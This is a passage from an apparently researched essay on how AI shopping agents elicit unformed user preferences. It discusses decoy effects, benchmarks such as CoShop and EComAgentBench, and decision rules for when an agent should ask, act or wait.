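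This last point makes the dispute hard to settle. Suppose the traveller buys the $440 flight because of the decoy, enjoys getting to bed early, and books early flights from then on. An observer who met her a year later would find a stable preference and might assume she had always had it. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference.

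A better test would measure people's dispositions before they saw any options. Researchers could ask travellers how badly a late night affects them, give them randomly chosen lists of flights, repeat the exercise with different lists some weeks later, and ask after each trip whether they would book the same flight again. If preferences are mostly inherent, the answers about late nights should predict travellers' choices whichever list they saw, and those swayed by a decoy should tend to regret it. If preferences are mostly constructed, the lists should predict choices better than the answers do, and travellers should feel little regret. The lists must be random because a traveller who always sees the same kind of list will look consistent under either view.

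For an agent, where a preference comes from matters less than whether it holds when the options change. Isford would presumably dislike the 737 MAX whatever other flights were listed, but the value she puts on landing two hours earlier may change with the list. Under the synthesis that Kivetz and colleagues propose, an agent would do better to remember that she hates being tired the next morning than to remember a dollar figure she gave once.

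### Written briefs and shortlists

Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two shopping tools in a controlled experiment in a simulated online store. Online shoppers usually cut a large range down to a few promising products and then compare those more closely, and each tool supported one of these stages. For the first stage, shoppers told a recommendation tool how important each attribute was and the lowest level they would accept, and it produced a personal list of products. For the second, they could line up the products they had picked out in a table and sort them by any attribute.

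Both tools had a substantial effect. Shoppers with the recommendation tool searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. Shoppers with the comparison table also seriously considered fewer but better products, and they made better decisions by some measures.

This is good evidence that a brief can be useful even if it is incomplete. In effect, the shoppers wrote one when they entered their weights and minimum levels, and it helped them. But they still compared products and made the final choice themselves, so they could ignore somewhat inaccurate weights once they saw the list. They couldn't do this if an agent bought straight from the brief.

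Minimum levels are riskier than weights because they remove products before the shopper sees them. Isford asked for a fare below $500. She would probably have wanted to know about an otherwise perfect flight at $505, but an agent that took her limit literally would have dropped it. People often give a round number as a limit without working out whether they would accept something slightly above it.

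A shopper's instructions can also be wrong about what matters. Suppose one of Hsee's students, who did not know the range of distortion ratings, had written instructions for an agent. To judge by the prices, the student would probably have asked for a player that holds a lot of discs, and the agent would have bought the 20-disc model. Yet students who compared the two were willing to pay $24 more for the other one. The student might have been disappointed on seeing what else was available, even though the instructions were sincere. One sentence about typical ratings would have been enough to prevent the mistake. An agent booking a flight could tell the traveller what fares and journey times are normal on the route before asking for a budget.

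Showing the person a shortlist lets them compare options again, but the agent now decides which options they compare. The agent may also misread their choice. A traveller who picks the $440 flight over the $310 one appears to value an hour of earlier arrival at $48.75 or more ($130 divided by 2 hours 40 minutes). In the example, the true figure was $45, and she chose the $440 flight because of the decoy. If the agent uses the higher figure to choose which flights to show next time, she will see more early, expensive flights and have fewer chances to correct the figure. The agent could check by dropping the $465 flight and seeing whether she still prefers the $440 one.

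Doctors face a similar problem. Under informed consent, a doctor explains the options and the patient decides. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients form their preferences while listening to the explanation, a doctor who only supplies facts still influences the decision. MacLean concludes that doctors should recognise that they are helping to form the patient's preferences and take care not to dominate, but he offers no simple rule for this. A shopping agent may also know much less about its user than a doctor knows about a patient, which would make this harder.

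Asking for approval before paying does not remove the problem if the agent presents only one flight. Like the students who saw one dictionary, the traveller then judges the flight by whatever she can assess without a comparison. She can easily tell that a 9 p.m. landing is convenient, but $440 may seem normal if she does not know the route. She could well approve the purchase without learning that another flight was available for $310.

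## A test of agents whose users do not yet know what they want

In June 2026, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin published *Beyond expert users*, which describes a test of shopping agents in which the shopper can judge only the features she has learned about. In most tests, the shopper already knows what she wants. Some give the agent all her preferences at the start. Others hide them but use a simulated user (a program, usually a language model, that plays the shopper) who can state any of them when asked.

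CoPref, the model of this shopper, keeps a list of the features on which she has formed a preference. The agent can add to the list by talking to her, and what it has to do depends on the type of feature. For a search feature, she already has a settled preference, so the agent only has to ask. For an experience feature, she has no answer in the abstract but forms a preference once the agent shows her examples that mention it. For a credence feature, she doesn't know enough to react even to an example, so the agent has to explain the feature and the choices.

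These terms come from economics. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from those that she discovers only by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni later added credence qualities, which she can hardly verify even afterwards, such as whether her car needed the repair. The economists used the terms to explain how buyers find out what they are getting, whereas CoPref uses them to describe how buyers find out what they want.

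### Shopping for hiking boots

Suppose a woman planning her first backpacking trip asks an agent to buy waterproof boots in her size. The agent asks about her budget, how high the boots should be and how stiff the soles should be. She has bought plenty of shoes, so she can name a budget of $180. She cannot answer the other two questions, and rephrasing them would not help.

In the next turn, the agent shows her one boot that ends below the ankle and another that covers it, and she realizes that she wants the higher one. Both descriptions also mention a nylon shank, a strip that stiffens the sole, but she does not know what a shank is for, and looking at ten more boots with shanks would not teach her. The agent then explains that a stiff sole is better for rocky ground and heavy loads, while a flexible one is more comfortable on smooth paths. Since she will be carrying a tent over rocks, she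 now wants a stiff sole.

If the agent had stopped after two turns, a high, waterproof boot with a flexible sole would have matched everything she knew she wanted. She would have approved it and discovered the problem on the trail. A mountain guide could have answered all three questions immediately, so a feature can be a search feature for one person and a credence feature for another.

### What 25 people did when asked about sweaters

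To check whether people behave like this, the researchers surveyed 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The survey asked about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, participants could state a preference, say they did not care, or say they were unsure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

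This supports the idea that a question alone is sometimes not enough, but the survey had no comparison group. Some people who said they were unsure might have named a neckline if they had simply been asked again, since Slovic's review shows how readily people produce preferences when asked. The sample was also small, most respondents were under 30, and nobody had to pay for or wear the sweater. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, so at least one current model can explain necklines well enough for many people to choose one.

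### How CoShop works

CoShop is a benchmark that tests agents with CoPref shoppers. Its three catalogues contain 37,570 garments from the clothing chain H&M, 26,637 films from the rating service MovieLens and 39,050 books from the reading site Goodreads. Each catalogue has 100 simulated shoppers based on the records of real customers. A shopper's target is the last garment the customer bought, the last film they rated at least four stars out of five, or the last book they read. The features of that item are the preferences the agent has to bring out.

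The agent first talks to the shopper for up to five turns. In that time it can ask 20 questions, retrieve 50 items from the catalogue and show her ten of them. It then searches alone, looking at up to 250 items, and recommends five with a description of each. The shopper picks one, using only the descriptions and the preferences she has formed by then. The agent succeeds if she picks the target.

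Scoring the shopper's pick makes sense because a good list is of little use if she cannot recognise the best item on it. GPT-5.2 included the target garment in its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper chose it only 56% of the time. Some descriptions left out or invented features, and sometimes she had not learned enough to tell two similar items apart. When this step was replayed with complete descriptions and a fully informed shopper, she chose the target more often than the agent had ranked it first, for every agent tested. This is a reason to let an informed person make the final choice, although GPT-5.2 failed far more often because it left the target off the list (35% of cases) than because the shopper did not choose it from the list (9% of cases).

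CoShop sorts features by comparing each customer's past purchases with the catalogue. If the target is black, for instance, the score for colour is

$$s=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{catalogue}}}{p_{\text{user}}},$$

where $p_{\text{catalogue}}$ is the share of black items in the catalogue and $p_{\text{user}}$ is their share of the customer's purchases. A score below −1 makes colour a search feature, a score from −1 up to 1 makes it an experience feature, and anything higher makes it a credence feature. If 10% of the catalogue is black, a customer who bought black 40% of the time scores −2, so she can say that she wants black. One who bought it 10% of the time scores 0 and has to see examples. One who never bought it needs an explanation.

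This method is a sensible way to find settled tastes but a poor way to measure ignorance, because someone who has never bought a yellow dress still knows what yellow is. It classed colour as a credence feature for 29 of the 100 clothes shoppers, and the author's name as one for every reader. Vegan materials and toxin-free certification, which were credence features for all the clothes shoppers, fit the theory much better.

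### Scores by model and catalogue

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's GPT models, two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They also ran two easier versions of the test. In one, the agent received every preference at the start. In the other, the shopper still revealed her preferences during the conversation, but every feature was a search feature, so the agent could learn all of them by asking. The table shows how often the shopper ended up with the target.

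| Model | Clothes, all preferences given | Clothes, questions are enough | Clothes, CoPref shopper | Films, CoPref shopper | Books, CoPref shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

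No model succeeded more than 56% of the time with CoPref shoppers in any catalogue. An agent that ranked search results at random almost never succeeded. Averaged over the three catalogues, Sonnet's success rate was 94.3% when it had all the preferences and about 28% with CoPref shoppers.

The two easier versions help explain the drop. On clothes, Sonnet lost 28 percentage points when it had to ask for the preferences and another 33 when asking was no longer enough. GPT-5.2 lost 13 points and then 28. Both models were good at finding a garment from a full description, so searching was not their main problem.

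*Beyond expert users* reports a substantial drop at each step for every model and catalogue, but its film results don't show this. GPT-5.2 found only 31% of the films both when it was given all the preferences and when asking questions was enough to learn them. GPT-4.1 mini did better with CoPref shoppers (46%) than with full information (17%), partly because it often kept searching after its budget had run out and never gave an answer. Haiku reached its text limit on almost every film and book in the full-information test. The clothing results are therefore the best evidence that unformed preferences caused the failures.

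Finding one exact item among tens of thousands is also a harsh standard, so the researchers calculated a second score that gives partial credit for similar items. On clothes, GPT-5.2 scored 91.8, well above the 68.3 for ranking search results at random. On books, it scored 76.9, compared with 75.6 for random ranking, so its conversations with readers made almost no difference even with partial credit.

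### Too many questions and too few examples

One of the simulated shoppers, based on a 37-year-old H&M club member, asked for a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy", without a hood or pockets. In a ten-turn version of the test, GPT-5.2 replied with eight numbered questions, several of which had more than one part. The shopper could say that she wanted something casual, black and plain, but not how long the dress should be or what she wanted to pay. She asked what the different fabrics were like and chose cotton after an explanation.

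GPT-5.2 then used all 20 of its questions before showing her a single dress. It asked more than once whether she really wanted no pockets. When it showed her six dresses, she realised that she wanted a collar and a gathered waist and did not want to spend more than $40. The next search found the target, a black cotton dress for $33.88 with a large frill-trimmed collar. GPT-5.2 had earlier asked whether "nothing too fussy" meant that it should exclude ruffles, and a yes could have ruled out this dress.

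Sonnet asked the same shopper six questions at once, explained the fabrics and ended the conversation without finding the dress or showing her any others. Its final summary listed "no strong preference" for length, sleeves, closure and budget. She had said she was not sure about her budget, which Sonnet took to mean that she did not mind.

The larger models, Sonnet and GPT-5.2, tended to end conversations too soon. GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations and then typically examined about 190 items, even though the shopper had only partly described what she wanted. The smaller models typically used all five turns but learned little from them. In 35% of its conversations, GPT-4.1 mini repeated what the shopper already knew when she asked for more detail about an item. Haiku described products that did not exist in 47% of its conversations.

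No model brought out more than 54% of the shopper's preferences on average, and none explained technical features without being asked, even though the instructions described the three kinds of feature and told the agents to show examples or explain when a shopper seemed unsure. The instructions also warned the agents not to raise too many unknowns at once. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. In one message to a man buying a T-shirt, it asked eight times whether he was "still set on" a requirement, including the crew neck, the short sleeves and the lack of a hood.

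When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%, with no change to the model. If an agent mentions a boot's sole when showing the boot, the shopper has a chance to ask about the sole.

Access to past purchases did not help GPT-4.1 mini or gpt-oss-120b, the two models tested with it. This is weak evidence against Isford's proposal that a booking agent should start from a record of her preferences, because CoShop uses the same history to decide which preferences shoppers can already state. The agent could therefore learn the tastes that stand out most clearly in the history by asking about them. A stored preference is more useful to a traveller who is tired of repeating it or who, like Isford with the 737 MAX, forgets to mention it.

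### Easier and harder than real shopping

Simulated shoppers answer a list of eight questions without complaint and never give up and go to the shop's own website. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Asking too many questions would probably hurt an agent's results more with real people.

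CoPref shoppers also learn what they want too easily. A shopper who is supposed to prefer a gathered waist learns this from any description that mentions the waist, or from any explanation that covers gathered waists. In the sweater survey, by contrast, examples failed to produce a preference in 15% of cases and explanations in 25%. Descriptions and photographs also can't show some features, such as whether a boot will rub a hiker's heel.

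Other parts of the test are harder than real shopping. The target is whatever the customer last bought, and the shopper treats every recorded feature as something she wants. The real buyer of the black dress may have liked the collar and never noticed that it had no lining. She might also have been just as happy with a different dress, which CoShop's main score would count as a failure.

The simulated shopper can also mislead the agent. When she has not yet formed a preference, her instructions allow her to reply "I'm open to anything", and an agent that believes her fails. Real shoppers do this too, but in the sweater survey the researchers counted "I don't care" as a settled preference. The software that runs the test also causes some confusion by accident. It has to decide which preferences each question is about, and on 50 questions that the researchers checked by hand, its decisions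 matched people's 74% of the time. It too often had the shopper say that she did not know. The researchers tried to remove this problem by making agents name the relevant features in a fixed format, but the two models they report did much worse because they invented feature names. The results from that version therefore can't be used to measure how much the software's mistakes lowered the models' performance.

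Results can also depend on which model plays the shopper. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the model playing the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on difficult tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. CoShop uses gpt-oss-120b for every shopper, so GPT-4.1 mini's five-point lead over Sonnet on clothes is weak evidence of which is better. Sonnet's fall from 98% to 37% is far too large to be explained by the choice of shopper model.

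Once a CoPref shopper has formed a preference, she never changes it. This makes the agent's job easier than it would be with real shoppers, who change their minds as the options change. *AcCoRD* (2026), another simulated shopping test, includes some changes of this kind. Its shoppers may ask for something the shop does not sell and settle for an alternative when the agent cannot find it. They can also have soft preferences, meaning they will accept a less satisfying option. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models how a vague wish becomes more specific. For example, someone who wants a picture of an animal realises that it should be a pet, and then a cat.

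Because CoShop's target is fixed, the test also cannot measure whether a new preference was worth forming. The hiker who learns about soles avoids a painful trip, but a sweater shopper who learns about shoulder construction may spend ten more minutes choosing and end up with a different sweater that she likes no better than the first. CoShop would still count her new preference as progress. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to let people buy real products with different agents and ask them weeks later whether they were happy with what they bought.

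## Choosing what to ask the user and when to stop asking

A shopper who cannot answer a question may still respond to an example or an explanation, so an agent has to choose how to ask as well as what to ask.

### Ways of finding out what a person wants

The simplest method is to ask a direct question, such as "What is your budget?" The person can answer in seconds, but only if they already know the answer and can put it into words. Most people know their shoe size, but few know how much extra they would pay to arrive an hour earlier.

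In a pairwise comparison, the agent shows the user two options and asks which one she prefers. She doesn't have to put her preferences into words, but the agent learns little from each answer. Suppose a traveller picks a $310 flight that lands at 11:40 p.m. over a $440 one that lands at 9 p.m. The earlier arrival is worth less than $130 to her. If she picks the 9 p.m. flight when a second comparison lists it at $390, the earlier arrival is worth more than $80. The agent still can't tell whether she would take the 9 p.m. flight at $410.

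Conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to design and price products, extends this to several attributes at once. People choose repeatedly between invented products that differ in, say, price, arrival time and number of stops, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give to each attribute. In a common version, the value $v$ of a flight is the weighted sum of its attributes, and the chance that a person picks flight A over flight B is

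$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

If the two flights have the same value, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's value rises above the other's. The model can therefore handle an inconsistent answer, which would invalidate the simple reasoning about dollars per hour. But it may need a dozen or more choices from each person, which is reasonable in a paid survey and far too many for someone booking one flight. An agent could start with weights estimated from other travellers and ask only about the trade-off on which those travellers differ most.

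In critiquing, the agent shows the person a real item, such as a jacket, and she replies "like this but cheaper" or "less shiny". She only has to notice what is wrong with it, and seeing a shiny jacket may make her realize that she dislikes shiny ones. However, the agent cannot tell from "cheaper" how much quality she would give up. The first item also influences which items she sees next. If the agent starts with a leather jacket, she may end up with a very good leather jacket without ever seeing a wool coat.

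A language model can also lead an interview. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had a model write open questions or invent borderline cases for a person to judge, then used the conversation to predict that person's later judgments. They tested it on content recommendation, moral reasoning and deciding which email addresses are valid. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled, and people found the interviews less work. The interviews also brought up considerations people had not thought of, which is useful for someone with unformed preferences. However, none of the three tasks involved buying anything. The long lists of questions in *Beyond expert users* also show that a model can easily make an interview like filling in a form. Other researchers have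 since trained models to ask better questions, which requires suitable training data and access to the model.

An agent can infer a person's preferences from a saved profile or past purchases without asking her anything at the time. But she has to let the agent see her records, and she may not notice when it draws the wrong conclusion. For example, someone who has bought three cheap suitcases in four years may like cheap suitcases, or may be tired of replacing them.

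### What an answer is worth

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent buys. Suppose an agent has to choose between a cheap flight and a fast one for a traveller who cares mainly about either price or time. The agent estimates a probability of 0.6 that she cares mainly about price. The table shows what each flight is worth to her on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Flight | If she cares about price (0.6) | If she cares about time (0.4) | Average |
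|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Fast | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

Without asking, the agent should book the cheap flight, which is worth 6.8 on average. If it asks and she always answers correctly, she gets the right flight either way:

$$0.6(10)+0.4(9)=9.6.$$

The question is worth the difference, 2.8, less the nuisance of answering it.

People also give wrong answers, perhaps because they misread the question or haven't made up their minds. If her answer is right 80% of the time and the agent follows it, the average is

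$$0.6\,[0.8(10)+0.2(4)]+0.4\,[0.8(9)+0.2(2)]=8.32,$$

so the question is worth 1.52. If her answer were right only 56% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would do at least as well by booking the cheap flight whatever she said.

The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows. If it were 90% sure that she cared about price, the cheap flight would be worth 9.2 on average, and a perfect answer would raise this only to 9.9. An answer that was right 80% of the time would be useless, because the cheap flight would be the better choice even if she said "time".

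The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Suppose the annoyance of each question subtracts 1.2 from the value the traveller gets, and her first answer is right 80% of the time. If she says "price", the agent can be about 86% sure that her answer is right. A follow-up question that settled the matter would add only 1.0, so the agent should book. If she says "time", the agent can be only about 73% sure, because it had expected "price". A follow-up would then add 1.64, so the agent should ask it.

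### When to buy without asking

For a purchase with a right and a wrong outcome, this reasoning gives a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's own choice is right and $q$ the chance that it is right after asking. Let $V$ be the gain if it is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $a$ the cost of asking. Buying at once is worth $pV-(1-p)L$ on average, and asking first is worth $qV-(1-q)L-a$. Buying at once is therefore better if

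$$(q-p)(V+L)<a.$$

$V$ and $L$ appear together because an answer that prevents a wrong purchase both avoids the loss and secures the gain.

Suppose the right flight is worth $40 more to a traveller than she pays for it, and she would pay $6 to avoid answering a question. The agent has an 85% chance of choosing the right flight without asking and a 95% chance if it asks. If the ticket is refundable, a mistake causes her $10 worth of trouble. The left side of the rule is then 0.10 × $50 = $5, which is less than $6, so the agent should buy without asking. If the ticket is non-refundable and a mistake costs $300, the left side is 0.10 × $340 = $34, so the agent should ask.

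Now suppose the traveller cannot answer well, and asking would raise the chance only to 86%. For the non-refundable ticket, the left side falls to $3.40 and the rule favours buying without asking. That would still be a mistake. Buying at once would lose her $11 on average, asking first would lose her $13.60, and buying nothing would lose her nothing. The rule compares only buying and asking, so the agent also needs to check that buying is worthwhile at all, which is true only if

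$$p>\frac{L}{V+L}.$$

This minimum is 20% for the refundable ticket and about 88% for the non-refundable one. If the agent is below the minimum and the user cannot answer, it should wait to buy, and show her some flights or explain the choice until she can answer.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set out this way of choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. It did nothing when the chance was low, asked when it was moderate and went ahead when it was high. Horvitz also took into account that interruptions are worse for someone who is busy, so $a$ can change during the day. Opening a calendar by mistake wastes a click, but $L$ for a flight can be hundreds of dollars. The rule also does not cover whether the agent has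 permission to spend money, which it may lack even when it is almost certain of a person's taste.

### Whether agents know that a request is vague

The agent has to estimate $p$ itself. If it estimates a 95% chance of choosing the right non-refundable flight when the real chance is 85%, it calculates that asking would gain nothing and skips a question worth $28 after subtracting the bother of answering.

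A single confidence score can also hide why an agent is unsure. The shop may have forty similar shirts, or nobody may have told the agent the size, and asking the user helps mainly with the size. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two scores at every step. The agent first scored how much the request left open, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (critical details missing), then chose an action and scored its confidence in it. If the score for the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

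Matsnev tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where agents follow written instructions, and made half of the instructions vague by deleting words such as "black" or "leather". A second test used household chores in a text simulation, where a vague task might be to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the full instruction and carried on. Five models attempted 100 tasks in each test with each method.

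The score for asking, called F1, combines precision (of the tasks on which the agent asked, the share that were vague) with recall (of the vague tasks, the share on which it asked):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Reporting two figures raised F1 by about 0.28 over a method that reported only confidence, and by 0.21 over one that also stored its earlier confidence. On the shopping tasks, the two-figure method performed better with every model.

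The scores were still poor, with F1 averaging 0.455 on the shopping tasks. Since half of the tasks were vague, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Only one model, GLM-4.7, beat that, with 0.76. GPT-5.1 asked on about one in ten of the vague shopping tasks but nearly half of the vague chores. This may be because shopping requests rarely sound incomplete. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously lacks a place, whereas "find a shirt under $40" sounds complete even though thousands of shirts satisfy it. The untouched shopping instructions probably left some things open too, so some questions counted as mistakes may have been sensible.

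Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 barely changed the average F1 on shopping tasks, and raising it to 0.75 cut the average to 0.291. The best setting also varied by model. On the chores, the higher threshold raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A shopping company would have to retune the threshold whenever it changed models.

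GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions was also too high with every method in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. In the act-or-ask rule, this inflates $p$ and leads the agent to buy when it should ask. The extra reporting may also make agents less successful. Across all the tests, including some without vague tasks, agents that reported only confidence succeeded 28.6% of the time, and those that reported both figures succeeded 27.0% of the time. That difference could easily be chance, though Matsnev found that some of the failing agents had used much of their reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on what to do next.

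### Limits on the number of questions

A developer who doesn't trust an agent to know when to stop asking can limit the number of questions it asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with limits of one, two and three questions, which they call interruption budgets. One test, a version of WebShop, cuts each request to a few words, such as "Find me milks & creams". A simulated shopper knows the rest, such as dietary requirements, package size and the most she will pay, but reveals only what the agent asks about. The 160 test tasks withhold an average of 7.1 requirements each. Three other tests cover customer service for a retailer, an airline and a phone company.

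The table shows how many points, out of 100, agents gained when they could ask unlimited questions instead of none, and how much of that gain they kept when the number of questions was limited.

| Test | Questions asked without a limit | Points gained by asking | Gain kept with one question | Gain kept with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1.28 | 16.4 | 93% | 96% |
| Retailer | 3.76 | 21.5 | 35% | 76% |
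| Airline | 3.71 | 10.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Phone company | 2.60 | 7.6 | 34% | 76% |

The 93% partly reflects how the agents asked questions, so it doesn't show that one question is enough for shopping. A question here means a message, and agents often packed several requests into one. They also seldom asked a second question even when they could. Without a limit, they drew out only 31.1% of the hidden requirements, or about 2.2 of 7.1, compared with 25.8% when limited to one question. The limit made little difference because agents learned little from further questions anyway. Even without the limit, they never asked about roughly five of the requirements, and Zhang and colleagues regard these omissions as a larger problem in shopping than excess questions.

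The study also measures how much of the user's attention the questions take. Each question costs one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable:

$$A=\sum_{\text{questions}}\left[1+\left(1-\frac{r}{20}\right)+\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)\right].$$

A language model scores each question's readability, $r$, out of 20 and its value, $v$, out of 10. A question with $r = 16$ and $v = 8$ carries a penalty of 1.4 units. The value is low if the user has already given the answer or the agent could look it up.

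To check the formula, two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher score on the formula to be more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the number of words in the questions hardly mattered. Two annotators are a small sample, and neither was trying to buy anything, but the result fits the everyday experience of repeating an order number to a call centre.

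With these costs, one can work out who benefits from a limit. Averaged over the four tests, agents with no limit scored 49.4 and used 4.42 units of attention, while agents with three questions scored 46.6 and used 2.84 units. The additional questions therefore gained 2.8 points for 1.58 units:

$$\frac{49.4-46.6}{4.42-2.84}\approx 1.8\ \text{points per unit}.$$

A user who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit of bother is better off with the limit. The same person may well want the extra questions when choosing a wedding dress, but may not when buying socks. On the shopping tasks, telling agents that they had three questions increased the demand on users' attention by 10%, so stating a limit can also encourage agents to ask questions.

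Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that calculated the value of each question, much as in the flight example. The agent listed up to five interpretations of the user's needs, gave each a probability and estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely one. With the same limits, three GPT models that used this calculation asked as often as before but scored 4.5 points lower. In an earlier run, the estimates for the approved questions had no correlation with the judge's values. The calculation measured how much more certain the agent would become and left out how much the purchase would improve, so these results don't refute the theory. Learning whether a traveller prefers the left or right side of the plane could make an agent much more certain of what she wants without changing which flight it books. The models also guessed the probabilities themselves, which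 makes the result less surprising given Matsnev's findings.

Some models were much better at asking questions. With no limit, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the phone company test, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A tight limit makes more sense for GPT-4.1 than for Astra, since GPT-4.1 wastes most of its questions.

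An agent can also stop asking because it mistakes something it has read for an answer. In one version of the test, the model reviewed each question before sending it and blocked those it judged already answered. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by about 13% across the four tests. In the shop, however, the model treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. A list of available waist sizes does not show which one she wears. When Zhang and colleagues required the model to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper, the average shopping score across three models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

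### Needs spread over a request, a profile and old conversations

Some of the missing information may be in an account profile or a past conversation, where the agent can find it without asking the user. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. The average task has ten requirements. About six are in the request, two are in a profile that the agent can open, and the user reveals two only if the agent asks the right question. The agent has up to 100 steps to recommend one product, and it succeeds if that product is the intended one or another that meets every requirement.

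The table shows results for five of the seven models, with the share of requirements from each source that their recommendations met.

| Model | Tasks solved | Met: request | Met: profile | Met: answers to questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
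| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

Every model did worse on requirements from the profile than on those in the request. Since almost every model opened the profile, Du and colleagues conclude that the agents had the information but failed to use it. Asking the user more questions would not fix this.

The results for questions are harder to interpret because the agents' scores are a poor measure of how much they learned by asking. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, usually near the start, while Opus rarely asked and searched more than twice as often. Yet Opus met 68.6% of the requirements that the shopper would reveal only when asked, almost as many as GPT-5.4, though it cannot have heard about most of them. A product that meets eight known requirements often meets the other two by luck, especially if they are undemanding. In the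 worked example, a man looking for a wireless charger will reveal, if asked, that he wants an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection, which a great many chargers have.

Indirect wording mattered more than the number of requirements. The man with the charger asks for an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", meaning micro USB. On average, models solved 51.8% of tasks with at most one such clue and 27.2% of tasks with three or more. A short question ("Do you mean micro USB?") would settle many of these cases, but the scripted shopper responds only to keywords related to his hidden requirements. He also has a ready answer for each requirement and insists on compatibility with the "2-COIN operating system", a junk entry copied from the catalogue. Real shoppers are less sure what they want, but they are more helpful when asked to explain their wording.

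In *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the user's preferences are in old conversations rather than a profile. The researchers hid a conversation about shopping among dozens of others on subjects such as recipes and birthday plans. The agent had to find the relevant preferences and choose from more than 1.2 million products sold on Lazada, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia. In half of the 200 test tasks, it had to choose one product. In the rest, it had to choose several from the same shop within a budget, using a voucher.

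GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of tasks when it had to find the user's preferences by itself. The researchers also tested it with different kinds of help.

| Help for GPT-5 | One product | Several products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| A simulated user says whether anything is wrong or missing | 78% | 59% | 68.5% |
| A simulated user says which preferences are wrong or missing | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
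| The agent receives the relevant conversations | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

The user's corrections never included the right answer, so GPT-5 had to look for it again. The corrections seem to have helped a little, although a gain of 5.5 points over 200 tasks could be chance. Receiving the right conversations produced a much clearer gain of 14.5 points, but GPT-5 still failed about a fifth of the tasks. In an earlier sample of failures, Yu and colleagues found that the most common causes were recommending products without checking their attributes and choosing products from different shops. An agent that remembers someone wants cotton can still buy polyester if it doesn't check the material.

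### Whether a good memory makes questions unnecessary

One could object that agents will only need to choose questions temporarily. GPT-5 is now an old model, and memory is improving. Yu and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on these tasks and raised its success rate from 25.0% to 63.5%, about level with GPT-5. On this view, an agent that had read all of a person's receipts and messages would know what she wants, so asking her would only waste her time.

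A user's history is a good guide to repeat purchases, such as coffee or the usual Monday flight, and to facts that change slowly, such as a shoe size or an allergy. In these cases, memory raises $p$ so much that a question is rarely worth asking.

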